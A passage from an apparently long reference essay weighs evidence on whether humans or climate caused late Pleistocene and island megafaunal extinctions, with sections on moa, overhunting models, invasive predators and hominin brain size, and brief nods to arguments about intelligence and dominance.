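The only known Clovis skeleton is that of the Anzick child, who died in Montana at about 18 months old. The amount of heavy nitrogen in a person's bones depends partly on the protein they eat, and an infant's bones reflect its mother's diet. *Mammoth featured heavily in Western Clovis diet* (2024) compared the child's chemistry with that of local animals and found that mammoth was the largest source of the mother's protein, followed by elk and bison or camel. Zimmer (2024) reports that small mammals supplied 4% at most, and quotes Meltzer's objection to drawing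 conclusions about the whole hemisphere from "a single data point in Montana".

Eren has since proposed that the heavy nitrogen came from maggots in rotting meat, which also have high nitrogen values. People cannot digest as much protein as the result implies, Eren argues in Archaeology's *Did Clovis People Hunt Large Animals?* (2026). This is possible, but there is no direct evidence yet that the mother ate maggots. Meltzer's objection to the sample size is stronger. At the Belson site near the Great Lakes, residues on a few Clovis tools came from sheep or musk ox, deer or their relatives, and smaller mammals. *Clovis organizational dynamics at a Late Glacial campsite* interprets these as signs of opportunistic foraging. Diets may have differed between regions.

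Potter's team also found that the extinctions followed the first people south. Mammoths and horses disappeared from Alaska about 13,300 years ago, the large animals of the Clovis period were gone from North America by 12,800, and gomphotheres and giant sloths lasted in South America until about 11,600. Potter considers this strong circumstantial evidence that hunting was a major contributor, with climate change making the animals more vulnerable. However, the last two dates fall within about a century of the beginning and end of the Younger Dryas, respectively, which makes it harder to separate the effects of people from those of climate. If the disputed sediment DNA evidence is correct, horses also survived in Alaska until long after 13,300 years ago.

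Eren takes the scavenging result to mean that there is "no definitive scientific evidence for a human role" in the extinction of North America's mammoths and their relatives. That is fair if evidence means proven kills, but ambiguous sites don't support climate as the cause either. Broader evidence, including the survival of these animals through earlier ice ages, still points to people. The kill-site dispute also concerns only three kinds of animal out of at least 37 lost genera, and for many of the others there is much less kill-site evidence to dispute.

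### South America

The evidence that people regularly ate the extinct animals is strongest in southern South America. Luciano Prates and colleagues examined bones from 20 archaeological sites in Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, most of them between 13,000 and 11,600 years old. At 15 of the sites, more than 80% of the bones came from megafauna, according to Archaeology's *What Happened to South America's Megafauna?* (2025). Researchers had thought that people there hunted these animals only occasionally.

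The animals people hunted in South America included giant sloths, giant armadillos and horses. Prates and colleagues ranked animals by how much food they yielded for the effort of hunting them, and the extinct species probably ranked highest. According to Popular Archaeology's *Extinct South American megafauna were a staple*, people began to eat more guanaco, a wild relative of the llama, and other smaller animals only after the megafauna had largely disappeared, about 11,600 years ago.

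Hunters would have switched to guanaco whether they had used up the larger animals themselves or climate change had killed them, so the change in diet shows when the megafauna became scarce, but not why. Scavenging is possible here too, although it explains a diet that included horses less easily than one made up only of elephant-sized animals, because a horse carcass feeds fewer people for less time.

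Population trends in South America also offer some support for a human role. *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points* links the losses to growing human numbers and the spread of fishtail-shaped spear points. Nautilus' *What Happened to Ancient Megafauna?* (2024) describes the match as close in time and place. People and megafauna probably overlapped for longer than the spear points indicate, since Grayson and Meltzer note that the Monte Verde site in Chile makes it almost certain that people reached South America well before Clovis. If so, people apparently did the damage when they became numerous or adopted new weapons, not when they first arrived.

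The best alternative explanation is that the climate was changing quickly during the same centuries. That explanation has to account for why southern South America lost so many more species than sub-Saharan Africa, where the climate changed similarly. The evidence of butchery comes only from the Pampas, Patagonia and central Chile, and covers only some of the lost animals. For most of South America's lost genera, the case against humans still depends on timing and on comparison with other continents.

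### Northern Eurasia

The case for climate as the cause of the extinctions is strongest in northern Eurasia. Other hominins had lived in much of Eurasia long before *Homo sapiens* arrived, and *Homo sapiens* then lived alongside mammoths there for tens of thousands of years. Large mammals disappeared at different times in different places, and more than half of the genera that disappeared from Eurasia survived elsewhere. Musk oxen, for example, died out in Eurasia, and people have since reintroduced them.

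People seem to have disappeared from East-Central Europe some 1,400 years before the last mammoths there did. If the dates are right, local hunters cannot have killed those last mammoths. Hunters could still have reduced the herds earlier, and a few small groups might have been there later without leaving a trace.

Mammoths survived on Wrangel Island for more than 7,000 years after the ice age ended, so warming alone did not make all of the north unlivable for them. A defender of overkill can argue that remote and very cold places protected animals until people learned to live there, which would also explain why the losses were spread over a long time. Jens-Christian Svenning, who led the review of megaherbivore losses, told Nautilus that the global evidence can "really rule out" a major role for climate, and pointed to faster losses from about 50,000 years ago as people colonised Eurasia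 and Australia.

That conclusion seems too strong for northern Eurasia, since Eurasia was the only region in the global comparison where temperature change predicted losses. Hunting and shrinking habitat may well have worked together, but it is unclear how much each contributed to the loss of any particular species.

### Africa

*Homo sapiens* evolved in Africa, so Africa's large mammals have lived alongside humans longer than those of any other continent. Africa also lost the smallest share of its large-mammal genera of any continent, about a fifth.

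People were eating large animals throughout this time. Barkai (2026) analysed 71 collections of bones that people had left at sites in South Africa and Lesotho over about a quarter of a million years. Animals heavier than 296 kg made up 84% to 89% of the prey by weight in the Middle Stone Age collections and 53% in the Later Stone Age ones. The share from megaherbivores fell from about half to 8% between the two periods.

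These shares come from the minimum number of animals that could account for the bones. For example, three left thigh bones of one species must come from at least three animals. By this measure, average prey weight fell by 55% for every tenfold decrease in age. If that trend held from 250,000 to 2,500 years ago, two tenfold steps, the average would have fallen to 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20% of its original value. Counting every identified bone instead gives a fall of 41% per step, which leaves about 35% after two steps.

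A fall in the share of large animals among the kills does not show that their populations fell, since people may have found better ways of catching small ones. One possibility, according to Barkai, is that hunters reduced the largest animals and then moved on to smaller ones, as in the Americas but more slowly. Another is that people sought out fat, which large animals supply in quantity, because the human body can process only so much protein. Most of the older collections come from the coast and most of the later ones from inland, so the two periods may also differ because different animals lived in the two areas. Rising seas explain a late burst of large prey on the Cape coast but not the wider decline.

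Most of Africa's large species survived, whatever caused the decline. Wariness of people, the earlier loss of the most vulnerable species and human disease may all have helped, but the prey record cannot show which mattered most. It does show that people can hunt large animals for a very long time without wiping out most of the species. It is still unclear why Africa lost the few genera it did.

### What share people probably caused

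The table below is this reference's own synthesis. Its percentages are judgements, not published estimates, of the share of lost large-mammal genera that would have survived without people, even if climate change also contributed to their loss. The number beside each continent is based on Our World in Data figures and counts only genera that died out worldwide.

A loss is "well attributed" if the dates fit a human cause and many sites show that people regularly ate the animals. It is "probable" if the dates or the wider pattern point to people but direct evidence is missing or disputed, and "open" if climate explains the loss about as well as people do or the evidence is too thin. The low reading gives priority to local evidence for climate and assumes that many losses without direct evidence of hunting would have happened anyway. The high reading assumes that most animals alive after earlier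 ice ages would have survived the last one too without people.

| Continent (genera lost) | Well attributed | Probable | Open | Main reason | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (14) | None | Most genera lost 44,000–35,000 years ago | Genera with earlier or poorly dated losses | Losses followed human arrival, but there are no confirmed kills | 40% | 90% |
| North America (28) | None | Mammoths, mastodons and gomphotheres | Most other genera | People ate the elephants' relatives but may have scavenged them, and the climate changed abruptly | 40% | 90% |
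| South America (48) | Giant sloths, giant armadillos and horses in the south | Other genera lost as Fishtail points spread | Genera with few dates and no butchery evidence | Extinct animals were a staple food until they disappeared | 50% | 90% |
| Eurasia (4) | None | None | All, including mammoths | Overlap was long, losses were staggered and temperature predicts them | 20% | 70% |
| Africa (7) | None | None | All | Most large mammals survived beside hunters | 10% | 50% |

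Weighting each continent by the number of genera it lost puts the overall share of losses attributed to humans at about 42% on the low estimate and 86% on the high one. This counts a genus more than once if it lived on several continents. North and South America account for three quarters of the total, so most of the uncertainty comes from these two continents, where the spread of people and the end of the ice age are hardest to separate. Large mammals survived earlier ice ages, which makes the upper half of the range more likely.

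## Islands, and how few hunters it takes to end a species

On the continents, people often arrived while the climate was changing, so it is hard to separate the effects of people and climate on extinctions. This is easier on islands, because people reached most remote ones within the last few thousand years, after the ice age had ended and well within the range of radiocarbon dating. They also reached different islands at very different times, so each arrival is a separate test of what people do to animals that have never met them.

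These tests are flawed because settlers brought fire and usually rats, dogs or pigs, so their arrival combined several causes. Island species also tend to have small populations and nowhere to retreat to. Barnosky, Koch and colleagues report in *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents* that, partly for such reasons, researchers often dispute whether islands are a good guide to continents. But Barnosky and colleagues add that researchers have only rarely shown large island animals dying out from environmental change without people. One exception is the mammoths of St Paul Island in the Bering Sea, which disappeared about 5,600 years ago, long before anyone landed there.

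### The moa

When Polynesians settled New Zealand, it had nine species of moa, weighing from about 20 to 250 kg. For *A high-precision chronology for the rapid extinction of New Zealand moa* (2014), Perry, Wheeler and colleagues collected 653 radiocarbon dates on moa remains and used the 111 that were reliable and recent enough. They estimated how long the birds survived after the youngest of these dates. To date people's arrival, they used droppings and gnawed seeds left by the Pacific rat, which came with the settlers. Their central estimates put the arrival in the 1230s and the moa's extinction in the 1440s, about 210 years later. The widest range for the gap was 141 to 346 years.

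Richard Holdaway, Chris Jacomb and colleagues reported an even shorter gap in the University of Otago's *New Zealand's moa were exterminated by an extremely low-density human population* (2014). They measured it from the first evidence of people eating moa, rather than from the first rats. Dates on 93 pieces of eggshell showed that people first occupied the early camps of the eastern South Island after a volcanic eruption in about 1314. Another 270 dates, on moa from natural sites, put the extinction within a decade of 1425. Moa disappeared from the accessible eastern lowlands 70 to 80 years after the first evidence of hunting, and from the rest of the South Island about 20 years later. The two teams' extinction dates are about 20 years apart, so they disagree mainly about when the hunting began.

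Starting with about 400 settlers and growth rates known from other populations, Holdaway's team also estimated that fewer than 1,500 people lived in New Zealand at the peak of moa hunting, and about 2,500 when the last moa died. These estimates depend heavily on how long the hunting lasted, so a longer gap like the one Perry's team found would change them. Holdaway and Jacomb conclude that a small human population is no longer a good argument against human involvement in extinctions elsewhere. That seems right, but it doesn't show that equally few people could have caused the extinctions in North America, which is far larger and whose lost mammals mostly bred faster than moa.

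### Hunting, fire and rats

Climate is an unlikely cause of the moa's extinction, because it was fairly stable when people settled New Zealand. Genetic evidence in *Extinct New Zealand megafauna were not in decline before human colonization* (2014) indicates that moa populations were large and stable until they suddenly disappeared.

Fire is a more plausible cause of the moa's extinction. McGlone estimates in *The Polynesian Settlement of New Zealand* that settlement destroyed half the lowland and montane forests. But plenty of suitable habitat remained when Europeans arrived, and some moa species preferred open country. Perry's team also compared Wairau Bar, an early settlement with abundant butchered moa, with a site about 550 km away in the Dart River valley, which kept its forest. Moa vanished from both between about 1390 and 1430. Burning may have isolated some populations, but it cannot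 have been necessary for the birds to disappear.

New Zealand has much better direct evidence of hunting than Australia. Butchery sites full of moa bones are common across the country, many contain eggshell, and ancient DNA suggests that hunters targeted males sitting on nests. Pacific rats are far too small to threaten an adult moa, though they could have harmed smaller animals. Hunting was very probably the main cause of the moa's extinction.

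Hunting doesn't explain all of New Zealand's losses. Before European settlement the islands lost 30 bird species, three frogs and at least one reptile. Across the Pacific, the most vulnerable birds were large species that people hunted and small ground-dwelling species that rats could eat. New Zealand also lost Haast's eagle, a giant predator whose talon marks survive on moa skeletons, according to *Ancient DNA Provides New Insights into the Evolutionary History*. The eagle probably died out because people had eaten its main prey.

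### The Pacific, the Caribbean and Madagascar

Across the Pacific, bird extinctions followed people from west to east. Cooke and colleagues, who estimated undiscovered extinctions on these islands, found that one wave peaked around 840 BC, as people settled islands such as Tonga and Fiji. A larger wave peaked around 1300 AD, when people reached Hawaii, the Marquesas and New Zealand. At that peak, bird species worldwide were going extinct about 80 times faster than the background rate. In Tonga, a giant iguana and several ground-nesting birds disappeared so soon after people arrived that dating cannot measure the gap. Climate change could explain this pattern only if it had reached the islands in the same order and at about the same times as people did.

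Large birds were the most likely to disappear. *Shared traits underlie prehistoric bird extinctions on continents and islands* found that body mass had a stronger effect on islands than on continents, and that flightlessness raised the risk only on islands. This pattern fits hunting well, though flightless birds are also easy prey for introduced predators.

Ground sloths survived on Cuba and Hispaniola for thousands of years after the last ones disappeared from North and South America, so the warming at the end of the ice age did not kill them. People also reached these islands much later than the mainland. But the dates of human arrival and sloth extinction are less precise than the dates for New Zealand, and people and sloths may have overlapped for a long time. *Scientists' warning*, an overview of threats to island species, describes the evidence for a human role in the Caribbean as still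 controversial.

The same overview's account of Madagascar is too simple. According to the overview, the evidence that people caused the island's losses is overwhelming, and the elephant birds, the largest birds ever known, died out fairly soon after colonisation. But Perry's team cites Madagascar as a place where people and large animals apparently coexisted for a long time. How long depends on whether the disputed cut marks on elephant bird bones are genuine.

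*Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations* (Surovell, 2026) simulates a growing population of settlers and the archaeological sites they would leave. Even at modest growth rates, archaeologists should find sites from the first few centuries. A lasting settlement on Madagascar that left almost no trace for thousands of years would therefore be surprising.

Some researchers blame drought for Madagascar's extinctions, especially in the dry southwest. It may well have contributed, but it seems unlikely to have been enough without people. Stalagmites from Rodrigues, an island about 1,600 km to the east, record repeated severe droughts over the past 8,000 years, and the animals that later died out had survived the earlier ones. The last losses coincided with a drying trend, but also with growing human activity and the spread of livestock.

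Island extinctions are stronger evidence than continental ones that people can wipe out species in a stable climate. But people would probably wipe out a smaller share of species on a continent, where animals have more room and have usually evolved alongside more predators.

### The arithmetic of overhunting

It may seem implausible that a few hundred hunters could destroy a whole group of species. A simple equation shows why they can. Suppose hunters kill a fixed number of animals, C, every year:

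dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − C.

As before, N is the number of animals, r is their maximum growth rate and K is the number the habitat can support. Without hunting, the population adds rN(1 − N/K) animals a year. This increase is small when there are few animals to breed or the habitat is nearly full, and largest, at rK/4, when the habitat is half full (N = K/2). Hunters who keep killing more than rK/4 animals a year will eventually kill them all.

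Suppose a habitat can support 10,000 animals, it is full, and hunters kill 200 a year, or 2% of the original herd. What happens depends on how fast the animals breed:

| Maximum growth rate | Largest sustainable kill | Result of killing 200 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 50 | Extinct in about 60 years |
| 5% a year | 125 | Extinct in about 94 years |
| 10% a year | 250 | Settles near 7,200 |
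| 50% a year | 1,250 | Settles near 9,600 |

At a growth rate of 5%, the herd can never add more than 125 animals a year, so it shrinks by at least 75 a year. At 50%, it easily replaces the animals killed. Large animals usually take years to mature and have few young, so their growth rates are low. The same amount of hunting can therefore wipe out a large species but leave a small one almost as common as before. This would explain much of the bias towards large animals in extinctions even if hunters had no preference for them.

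Moa bred slowly. Perry's team assumed that New Zealand could support 120,000 of them and that their maximum growth rate was about 0.5% a year, so hunters could sustainably kill at most about 150 birds a year. If 100 settlers ate five birds each a year, they would have killed 500. The team calculated that killing birds at this constant rate would have wiped out 60,000 moa in 135 years. The human population was also growing. Landcare Research's *New study reveals timing for rapid and widespread extinction* (2014) summarizes the team's finding that 100 founders, growing in number by 1% a year and eating about five moa per person per year, would have eliminated the birds within 200 years.

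The assumed growth rate may be too low. Perry's team took it from an earlier simulation by Holdaway and Jacomb, using the average growth of a moa population approaching its limit, where growth slows. But the conclusion would hold even at 5% a year, ten times the assumed rate. The largest sustainable kill would then have been 1,500 birds a year, which 300 people would reach by eating five birds each. New Zealand may have had over a thousand people at the peak of the hunting.

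### Why hunters need other food

Hunters find it harder to keep killing the same number of animals as the animals grow rare. Killing 200 means killing one in 50 when 10,000 remain, but one in five when 1,000 remain. Hunters who put in the same effort every year would find and kill fewer animals.

The result can be very different if hunters kill a fixed share of the herd, as in the earlier hunting equation. Suppose they kill 2% a year of a herd whose maximum growth rate is 5%. They still kill 200 animals in the first year, but the herd levels off at 6,000 instead of dying out. Tripling the number of hunters would wipe out the herd, because they would then kill 6% a year.

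The prey can therefore survive only if the number of hunters stays low. A predator that depends on one species starves when that species becomes rare, and the prey may then recover. People, however, eat many things. Early settlers in New Zealand also ate seals and seabirds, which helped their population grow, according to *Origin and timing of New Zealand's earliest domestic chickens*. People gathering other food could still kill a moa they came across, even when moa had become too rare to be worth a special trip.

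Barnosky and colleagues' review of computer models supports this. In models with several kinds of food, slow-breeding prey were more likely to die out when hunters became numerous, because faster-breeding animals and gathered plants kept the hunters fed. In some models without this variety of food, large, slow-breeding animals were less likely to die out. The review suggests this was because those models assumed that there were few people and that hunters became less efficient as prey grew rare.

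### How naive prey raises the kill rate

The number of animals that hunters kill depends on how many they meet and how many of those escape. Suppose hunters meet 12% of a herd each year. If the animals are wary and only one in ten encounters ends in a kill, the hunters kill 1.2% of the herd each year. With a maximum growth rate of 5%, the herd settles at 7,600 animals. If the animals are naive and half the encounters end in a kill, the same number of hunters, with the same skill, kill 6% each year and the herd dies out.

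Haast's eagle hunted even very large moa, but defences against an eagle may have been useless against people on foot, and moa had never faced a predator that killed many adults. Damien Fordham, who worked on a later model of the extinction, told the NZ Herald that moa were "probably not resilient to anything that increased adult mortality". Naive prey can thus be vulnerable because of their slow breeding, which they cannot change by learning, as well as their behaviour.

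It is harder to show how much naivety contributed on the continents. Svenning and colleagues note that it is unclear how African animals adapted to human hunting. Animals under hunting pressure today sometimes evolve smaller bodies and faster reproduction, so adaptation might involve more than fear of humans.

### What fuller models add

The simple equation treats the prey as one well-mixed population. John Alroy's 2001 simulation of North America instead included 41 species of large animals and a general supply of plants and small game. Hunters spread across the continent and killed large animals as they met them, and even light hunting produced slow extinctions. In the best run, which Barnosky and colleagues describe, the hunters got only about 30% of their calories from large animals. The median time to extinction was 895 years, and the model correctly predicted survival or extinction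 for 34 of the 41 species.

About three quarters of the 41 real species died out, so guessing that all of them did would have been right about 30 times. The simulation shows that hunting could have caused the losses without specialised big-game hunters, but its score is only modest evidence that hunting did cause them.

Surovell's more recent model began with 100,000 prey animals that could increase by 14% a year, a typical rate for a plant-eater of about 700 kg. The human population started at 100 and grew by 1% a year at first, towards a limit of 10,000. Each person killed an average of 0.75 animals a year, and the human population did not shrink as prey became scarce, because people switched to other food. The prey died out after 514 years. When the human growth rate was 3.5%, they died out after 170 years.

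Surovell also ran the model with 10,000 random combinations of assumptions, and the prey died out in 99.1% of them, which is a reason to be careful with the result. The model was designed to study how researchers would date an overkill, so overkill was built into it. A model that nearly always produces extinction cannot explain why most large mammals survived in Africa. Barnosky and colleagues raise a similar problem with older models of hunters and a single prey species, in which extinction may be mathematically inevitable.

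The most direct test of whether slow breeders died first comes from Australia. Bradshaw, Johnson and colleagues (2021) modelled 13 extinct species and eight living ones in *Relative demographic susceptibility does not explain the extinction chronology of Sahul's megafauna*. (Sahul is the landmass that Australia and New Guinea formed when sea levels were low.) They gradually increased the pressure on each species, for example by removing more animals or reducing the survival of the young. At each level of pressure, they ran 10,000 simulations and counted how often the population fell below 50 females.

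As expected, species with longer generations were generally at greater risk. But the species the models ranked as most vulnerable to each kind of pressure were not the first to disappear. Five of the eight living species, including the emu and the common wombat, appeared at least as vulnerable as most of the extinct ones. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore reject the idea that unselective hunting and differences in breeding explain the order of the extinctions.

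This counts against the simplest version of overkill, but not against hunting in general. The models left out how easily each species could avoid people. Wombats hide in burrows, and red kangaroos can hop away, probably faster than their extinct relatives could walk. The fossil dates may also be too poor to give the true order of extinctions. But the theory becomes hard to test if every unexpected survivor gets its own explanation.

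A broader pattern partly resolves this problem. Barnosky and colleagues report that almost all the slow-breeding species that survived in Australia, Eurasia, the Americas and Madagascar are active at night or live in trees, mountains or deep forest, where hunters would have met them less often. The pattern does not hold in Africa, where large, slow-breeding animals also survived in the open, but elsewhere it fits hunting much better than climate change.

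The order in which moa species disappeared is also uncertain. Perry's team found little difference between the largest and smallest species. *Was extinction of New Zealand's avian megafauna an unavoidable consequence*, by Tomlinson, Lomolino and colleagues including Perry, later modelled six species separately. According to the NZ Herald, the species in this model disappeared at different times, between 95 and 315 years after people arrived. People hunted the larger species at nearly twice the rate of the smaller ones, but some smaller species with limited ranges died out first. The simple arithmetic is therefore a better guide to which kinds of animal are at risk than to which will die out first.

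### Extinction without intent

None of these models includes a wish to exterminate a species. The hunters meant to kill individual animals for food, and extinction was a side effect of many such decisions. Even a species nobody depended on for food could die out this way, because a rare animal could still be worth killing whenever someone met one.

Brook and Johnson (2006), in *Selective hunting of juveniles as a cause of the imperceptible overkill*, modelled people killing young *Diprotodon*. They found that one or two kills a year for every ten people would have driven the species to extinction within centuries. The hunters may not have noticed the decline, which Brook and Johnson describe as "all but imperceptible" on the scale of a human lifetime. Such hunting would need no advanced weapons and would leave few kill sites, which makes the lack of kill sites in Australia less surprising.

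A slow decline can end quickly. By Surovell's equations, about 60,000 of the original 100,000 animals are still alive 450 years after people arrive, and all are gone 64 years later. For most of that time, each generation would see herds only slightly smaller than its parents had seen. The last generation or two would see a collapse, but by then the human population would be large and the animals few.

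People in New Zealand probably noticed that moa were becoming scarce. Holdaway's team estimates that moa were rare luxuries for several decades before they disappeared, so older people would have remembered eating them often. Māori ancestral sayings also preserve some memory of the early extinctions, according to *Human Perceptions of Megafaunal Extinction Events Revealed by Linguistic Analysis*. But people who saw fewer moa nearby would not necessarily have known that soon none would be left anywhere. Sean Tomlinson, who led the later modelling study, told the NZ Herald that detecting the rates of decline might have been "impossible" even with modern conservation methods.

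Noticing the decline would not have been enough to save the moa. Tomlinson and colleagues estimate that people killed only 4% to 6% of the birds each year and took 2.5% to 12% of their eggs. In their simulations, moa survived only if people left at least half of New Zealand's land unhunted and killed no more than 1% of the birds each year. The University of Adelaide's *Human settlement key to extinction of New Zealand's iconic moa* (2025) describes such large reserves as extremely difficult to establish because of the settlers' social structures and reliance on wild food. A community that spared its own moa would also have needed its neighbours to do the same.

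## Whether intelligence was the cause

People very probably caused many of the extinctions, but not necessarily because they were more intelligent than their victims. They were also newcomers, ate almost anything, and could keep killing a species long after it had become rare. If intelligence was the cause, several other things should also be true, but only some of them are. Unintelligent newcomers should do far less damage than people, other intelligent animals should do at least some, and hominins with larger brains should do more than hominins with smaller ones. Victims with larger brains should also have survived more often.

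### Killers that are not clever

In the past 500 years, introduced predatory mammals have contributed to the extinction of 87 bird, 45 mammal and 10 reptile species, according to Deakin University's *Invasive predators major cause of species extinctions* (2016). That is 58% of all recent extinctions in these groups. Rodents such as black rats and house mice contributed to 75 of these 142 extinctions, and feral cats to 63. Across all animals, introduced species of all kinds were one driver of 261 out of 782 extinctions, according to *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*. They contributed to more extinctions than hunting or farming did.

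A predator counts here even if it was only one of several causes of an extinction, and people were often hunting and clearing land on the same islands. Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2004) compared 220 islands in *Avian extinction and mammalian introductions on oceanic islands*. Bird species were more likely to have disappeared from islands where more kinds of predatory mammal had become established after European colonisation, and the effect was stronger for birds that lived nowhere else. People had reached all the islands, so human presence alone cannot explain the difference. But islands with more kinds of predator may also have had more settlers, which would produce some of the same pattern.

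The evidence is most disputed in Australia, which has lost at least 40 mammal species since 1788, more than a third of the world's modern mammal extinctions. Wallach and Lundgren (2025), in *Review of evidence that foxes and cats cause extinctions*, argue that biologists have blamed red foxes and cats based mostly on expert opinion. They compared the last record of each lost population with the date the predators reached the area. For 44% of the populations attributed to foxes and 20% of those attributed to cats, they could not confirm that the predator came first. They also found no sign that threatened mammals were scarcer where or when cats were more common.

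Woinarski, Legge and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*, reply that a last record is a poor guide to an extinction date in remote country that collectors rarely visited. The same problem makes fossil species seem to vanish earlier than they did. In their reanalysis, every valid last record came after cats arrived, by an average of 41 years. They also cite reintroductions of native mammals, which usually succeed where managers have removed or fenced out cats and foxes and fail where they have not.

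The reintroductions are the closest thing to an experiment in this dispute, and they make it very likely that the two predators wiped out many Australian mammals. But Wallach and Lundgren are right that the global counts depend heavily on judgement. Tim Doherty, who led the analysis behind the 58% figure, also co-wrote the reply. The figure is best treated as rough.

Guam is a clearer case, and the predator there was less intelligent. The brown tree snake reached the island in the 1940s, probably on a cargo ship. *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake* (2003) found that it had severely affected 17 of the 18 native bird species surveyed. Twelve species, native and introduced, had probably stopped breeding on the main island. At one forest site, declines of at least 90% took an average of 1.6 years. Birds that could nest and roost where snakes were uncommon lasted best. Similarly, the slow-breeding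 mammals that survived human hunters mostly lived where hunters rarely met them.

Most of Guam's losses were local. Future Earth's *Invasive snake has impacts that cascade through forests on Guam* (2017) names only the Guam flycatcher as extinct worldwide among the ten forest birds that the snake eliminated. Guam also lost its crows to the snake, even though crows are among the best problem solvers of any birds. The species survives on the neighbouring island of Rota.

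Even an organism without a brain can drive other species to extinction. *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues, 2019) attributed declines in at least 501 amphibian species to chytridiomycosis, a skin disease caused by two species of chytrid fungus. It listed 90 of these species as confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90% of their numbers. The declines peaked in the 1980s, before anyone had identified the disease, so most of the evidence is retrospective.

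Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020) called the data and methods behind the figure of 501 deficient and said that nobody yet knew how many species the disease had affected. Scheele and colleagues replied that this standard of evidence was too narrow, and stood by their number. The total is hard for outsiders to check, but the basic finding does not depend on it. Biologists have watched frogs die in large numbers in undisturbed forest. *Archival mitogenomes identify invasion by the Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis CAPE lineage* uses DNA from museum specimens to trace one African amphibian's extinction in the wild to a particular strain of the fungus.

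The damage done by the disease follows a similar geographic pattern to the damage done by humans. The fungus probably came from Asia, where Scheele's team found no reported declines, and it did most of its damage in Australia and the American tropics. Researchers know less about Asian amphibians, which could partly explain the lack of reported declines there. But we would expect this pattern if hosts that evolved alongside the fungus had some resistance to it, just as African mammals may have had some defence against people.

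Like hunters who have other food, the fungus does not depend on any one species. It infects many species and persists in hosts it doesn't kill, so it can keep infecting a rare frog until none are left.

### The reply that people carried them

A defender of the claim can answer that an intelligent species still caused these extinctions. Rats, cats, the snake and the fungus travelled with people, and human trade and ships required intelligence.

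This is correct about responsibility. Most of the victims would have survived if people had stayed at home, so their extinctions belong in any count of losses that humans caused. The argument gives much less support to the idea that the more intelligent species wins. Human intelligence explains how the rats reached the island, but the birds died because they nested on the ground and had no defence against rats. They would have died in the same way if a drifting tree had carried the rats ashore.

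Some extinctions had nothing to do with people or animal intelligence. Many marine species died out in the Late Devonian, roughly 370 million years ago. One hypothesis is that the spread of the first forests caused this. Deep roots would have broken up rock and released nutrients, which washed into the sea and fed blooms of algae, and the decaying algae used up the oxygen. Geologists also consider volcanic eruptions and cooling as possible causes, so plants may not have been the main one. If they were, they killed off many other species without perceiving or wanting anything.

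According to *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to cause extinctions. Sam Altman's proposed mechanism, in which two species want the same thing and only one can have it, is competition. Among species other than humans, competition seems to be less dangerous than predation. Humans are unusual because they both eat other species and take over their land.

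### Clever animals that have wiped out nobody

No biologist has documented an extinction caused by great apes, elephants or dolphins. Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees never had the fate of mice in their hands applies to all of them.

The case of the mice is awkward for the strong claim. On the encephalisation quotient, a measure of relative brain size, a chimpanzee scores four to six times as high as a mouse, while a human scores only about two to three and a half times as high as a chimpanzee. If the size of the gap decided the outcome, chimpanzees should be more dangerous to mice than people are to chimpanzees. The quotient is a crude measure of intelligence, but it is hard to think of a better one that would reverse which gap is larger. A defender of the claim would have to say that extinctions begin only above some threshold of ability, which only humans and perhaps their closest relatives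 have crossed.

These harmless animals are limited evidence, for two reasons. A species that chimpanzees wiped out in a tropical forest 200,000 years ago would probably have left no trace, because bones rarely survive there. Chimpanzees have also hunted red colobus monkeys so heavily at Ngogo in Uganda that the monkeys have become much scarcer there.

The more important difficulty is that apes, elephants and dolphins have lived beside their neighbours for a very long time, whereas the rats and snakes in the previous examples had just arrived. Rats in their native range don't wipe out the local birds either. A fair test would be to release apes and rats on similar islands and compare the results, but people have released a great many rats and very few apes. The existing comparison therefore shows that high intelligence is not enough to make a species drive its long-standing neighbours extinct,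 but it doesn't show what an intelligent species would do as a newcomer.

### Brain size and tools among hominins

Hominins are a better test, because their brains tripled in size while they lived among the same kinds of animals. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) analysed fossils of 88 carnivore species from the past four million years, 79 of which have disappeared from the region. Over that time, average hominin brain volume rose from under 500 cubic centimetres to around 1,500. The extinction rate of carnivores heavier than 21 kg rose with it, while the rate for smaller carnivores did not change.

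Faurby's team suggests that hominins took food from large carnivores, at first by scavenging or by driving them off their kills, perhaps with thorny branches, and later by hunting the same prey. Small carnivores catch many little animals and eat them quickly, so hominins could take less from them. Each hominin would not have needed to eat much meat. As hominins learned to use more kinds of food, more of them could live in one area, and together they could have eaten a lot of meat. American black bears also eat mostly plants, yet in some regions they are the most important mammal predator because there are so many of them.

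Forest cover fitted the extinctions about as well as hominin brain size did. Forests shrank as brains grew, and the two trends are so closely correlated (R² = 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match) that their effects cannot be separated using fossils alone. Faurby and colleagues therefore looked at Africa today, where large carnivores make up a smaller share of local carnivore species in places with more human influence. The relationships with climate and forest were too weak to explain the ancient decline. In North America, which had no hominins for nearly all of that period, the share of large carnivores stayed level or rose slightly.

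The team concludes from this that only hominins could plausibly have caused the extinctions. That seems too strong. Human influence today comes from farms, roads and rifles, so it is little evidence of what an australopithecine with an ape-sized brain could do to a sabre-toothed cat. Brain size also rose fairly steadily, so almost anything else that rose steadily, such as hominin numbers or the quality of their tools, would fit the extinctions too.

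*Temporal Change in Functional Richness and Evenness* also reports that fewer new carnivore species evolved from the later Pliocene onwards, a drop that began before extinction rates peaked. Rising extinctions therefore cannot explain all of the decline in diversity.

One of Faurby's tests helps distinguish the effect of brains from that of tools. If the rise in extinctions had begun with stone tools, the extinction rate should have been flat until hominins started using them about 3.3 million years ago, or until tools became widespread by 2.6 million. Models with a delayed start fitted worse than one in which brain size mattered for the whole four million years. The team describes the support for this as only moderate, and uses it as weak evidence that hominins stole meat before they hunted. *Early Pleistocene faunivorous hominins were not kleptoparasitic* disputes the stealing and argues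 that hominins hunted small and medium-sized animals, but accepts that they probably crowded out other predators.

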